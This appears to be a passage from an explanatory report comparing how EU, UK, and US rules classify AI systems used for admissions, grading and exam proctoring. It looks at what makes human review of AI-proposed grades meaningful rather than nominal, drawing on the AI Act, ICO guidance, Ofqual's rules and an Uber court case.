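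### What the AI Act lists as high-risk

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR covers individual decisions. The Act's heavier duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and its Annex III lists four uses in education. The examples below come from *Education and vocational training*, a page on the European Commission's AI Act help site.

| Listed use | Example on the list | Example outside it |
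|---|---|---|
| Deciding admission or assigning people to schools and courses | Software that evaluates applications and test scores | A site that suggests degree programmes to match a student's interests |
| Evaluating learning outcomes | Software that proposes grades counting towards a final evaluation | A pronunciation tool whose feedback plays no part in grades |
| Assessing what level of education someone should receive | A placement tool that recommends a beginner, intermediate or advanced class | Course suggestions for a student's own use |
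| Detecting prohibited behaviour during tests | Software that monitors an online exam | A plagiarism check on homework |

Adding a human reviewer does not take a system off this list. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which human involvement can't change. Software that proposes final grades is therefore high-risk even if a teacher checks every one. By contrast, Article 22 does not apply to a decision if a human is involved enough in making it.

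Most AI tutors fall outside the list because the Commission includes only summative evaluation, which counts towards a grade or qualification. It excludes formative evaluation, which helps students improve as they go along. A tutor that adjusts the difficulty of exercises is therefore not high-risk. But a learning assistant that writes a report at the end of each unit is high-risk if teachers use the reports to decide grades.

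A school could cross this line by accident if it bought an AI tutor for practice and then counted the tutor's mastery estimates towards final grades, which would be a new, high-risk purpose. Under Article 25 of the Act, an organisation that changes a system's purpose in this way takes on the provider's duties.

The boundary is also unclear for the pupil whom the tutor proposed to move from division to fractions. The draft guidelines exclude systems that adjust the difficulty of course materials, but include systems that determine the most suitable course or training module for a student to take next. Starting fractions within the same class looks more like an adjustment of difficulty, while moving to a higher set looks more like a choice of course.

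Some systems are unlawful whoever makes the final decision. Except for medical or safety reasons, the Act bans AI that infers students' emotions in educational institutions, even if a teacher has the right to ignore the output.

### What a vendor can exempt

Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt a system on the list if the system does one of four things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
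- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment.

Such systems are exempt because they are considered not to materially influence the outcome. The provider assesses this itself but must document the assessment and show it to the authorities on request. The provider can never exempt a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their abilities or behaviour. The European Commission expects that AI affecting someone's educational path will often involve profiling.

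Its examples of exempt systems include a calculator that averages a year's grades, a tool that checks an exam for ambiguous wording, and one that flags a teacher who suddenly marks a group of students lower than usual. For the last tool, "proper" review has to be meaningful and comprehensive, and the reviewer should consider what the teacher took into account as well as what the software found.

Software that proposes a grade can't qualify as preparation. The Commission accepts general information, such as references to the relevant rules, but not a specific recommendation or an evaluation of the case. Under both this approach and the SCHUFA judgment, a proposal can largely settle a decision that somebody else formally makes.

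One of the Commission's exemptions is hard to reconcile with this. A person supervising an online test sees a student looking away from the screen, suspects cheating, and asks an AI system to confirm it. The system analyses the student's data and reports that the behaviour is consistent with cheating. The Commission treats this as improving a completed human activity, since the person had the suspicion first. But the system is evaluating an individual case, and its report might lead someone to open an investigation when they would otherwise have dropped the matter.

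The guidelines may still change. The Commission published them for consultation in May 2026. It planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to the compliance software company Secure Privacy. They are not binding, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out, but national authorities will probably follow them.

### What Article 14 requires, and when

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and stop the system. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation.

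The wording concerns what reviewers are able to do, so a provider could supply a clear warning about automation bias and a working override button, and a teacher could still approve everything. Warnings may also have little effect. The Greek teachers in the grading experiment distrusted AI grading in general, yet left much of its error uncorrected.

Under Article 26, the school itself must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. Article 86 will allow students significantly affected by a decision to ask for an explanation of the AI's role in it.

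These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. A system already on the market by then is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

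A private college could therefore keep an unchanged grading system for years without these rules applying to it. Vendors often replace the underlying language model, so much will depend on whether that counts as a significant change in design. A state school's deadline may depend on whether it counts as a public authority.

The same regulation relaxed a duty already in force. Organisations that use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough. Now they must take measures to help staff learn about it, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A training record is therefore evidence that a school complied with this duty, but not that its teachers can spot a wrong grade.

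Technical standards could eventually define "effective" oversight more precisely. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then. The others were still in development.

### Meaningful involvement in the UK

In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful in particular cases.

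Failing the test has milder consequences in the UK than in the EU. Since February 2026, UK organisations have been free to leave most significant decisions to software, as long as they give the person information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. A British university might therefore lawfully let software decide a grade where an EU university would need one of the three exceptions.

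Guidance on AI from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, predates the Act but is more specific about reviewers. They need the authority and competence to go against the AI's recommendation, and they should weigh it up and consider other factors rather than apply it routinely. If reviewers usually agree with the AI and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. Under this guidance, the teacher who changed three grades should be able to show how she examined the other 97.

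The 2020 A-level grades show that whether a decision is considered automated can depend on which human contributions one counts. Ofqual maintained at the time that its model did not involve automated decision-making, because teachers and exam board staff took part in the process. But the model used teachers' proposed grades only in very small classes. The model's withdrawal left unresolved whether its use amounted to automated decision-making.

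In 2024 Ofqual told exam boards that using AI as the sole marker of students' work would not comply with its regulations, which require human judgement in marking. It also cited the risks of bias, inaccuracy and lack of transparency. AI can still help with tasks such as checking the quality of human marking. This rule is stricter than data protection law, but it applies only to qualifications that Ofqual regulates, such as GCSEs and A-levels, and not to homework, mock exams or university essays.

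A ban on AI as the sole marker leaves open how much the human marker has to do. An examiner who records a mark before seeing the AI's clearly contributes human judgement. If she sees the AI's mark first and accepts it after ten seconds, the AI may in practice be the only marker, even though two are recorded.

### State rules in the US

American states differ in which decisions they reserve for people. Illinois passed a law in 2025, effective January 2026, that bars community colleges from using AI as the only source of instruction in place of a qualified faculty member. Faculty may still use AI to supplement their teaching, and the law does not specify who grades students' work. Texas lets its scoring engine determine most scores for written answers on state tests.

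California's privacy regulator finalised more detailed rules in 2025. Businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions must comply by January 2027. In education, these decisions include admission, credentials such as degrees, and suspension or expulsion. The rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have the "authority to make or change the decision".

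These rules cover for-profit businesses above a certain size, so they leave out public schools and most universities. A single essay grade probably falls outside them unless it determines whether a student gets a credential. A business whose reviewer meets all three conditions avoids the duties that apply to automated decisions, which gives businesses a reason to add a reviewer.

### What would count as evidence

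The regimes overlap a good deal on authority, competence and information. They are much vaguer about time and results.

| Evidence | GDPR and the 2018 guidelines | EU AI Act | UK Act and ICO guidance | California's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can change the decision | Can disregard, override or reverse the output | Can go against the recommendation | Can make or change the decision |
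| Competence | Competent to change the decision | Competent and trained | Competent to disagree | Knows how to interpret the output |
| Information | Considers all relevant data | Understands the system's limits and output | Considers the data and other factors | Analyses the output and other relevant information |
| Time | No set minimum | No set minimum | No set minimum | No set minimum |
| Changed outcomes | No set rate, but real influence is necessary | System logs, but no set rate | No set rate, but routine agreement needs justification | No set rate |

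The time available for review is easy to check, and it can contradict all the other evidence that a human makes the decisions. Suppose a university gives a lecturer full authority over 120 AI-graded essays of 1,500 words each, trains her, and shows her every essay. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take her 12 hours. If her timetable allows only two hours, she has one minute per essay and can't read most of them.

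Courts can examine whether a formal reviewer took a real part in a decision. In 2023, Uber argued before the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that its staff had been involved in deactivating several drivers' accounts, but the court found that their part was little more than symbolic. Uber had not made clear, for example, what qualifications and knowledge the staff had. The case concerned work, but a school that could only name its reviewers would be in a similarly weak position.

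Few disputes get that far, however, and a student may not know there is anything to dispute. In 2022, Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, reviewed 41 policies on human oversight. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what such policies expect of them, and that the policies can make faulty systems seem acceptable. A reviewer who changes nothing may also take the blame when a grade is wrong. Green proposed requiring agencies to show that oversight works before they rely on it.

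Before using a grading tool for real grades, a school could test whether its reviewers catch planted errors. It would keep the results, along with records of the reviewers' workloads and of which grades they changed and why. None of the legal regimes explicitly requires such a test, but it would provide much better evidence than a signature that reviewers have real influence over grades.

A minimum override rate would be a poor substitute. If the law required teachers to change at least 5 per cent of grades, a teacher who received 100 proposed grades, two of them wrong, would have to change three correct ones to comply.
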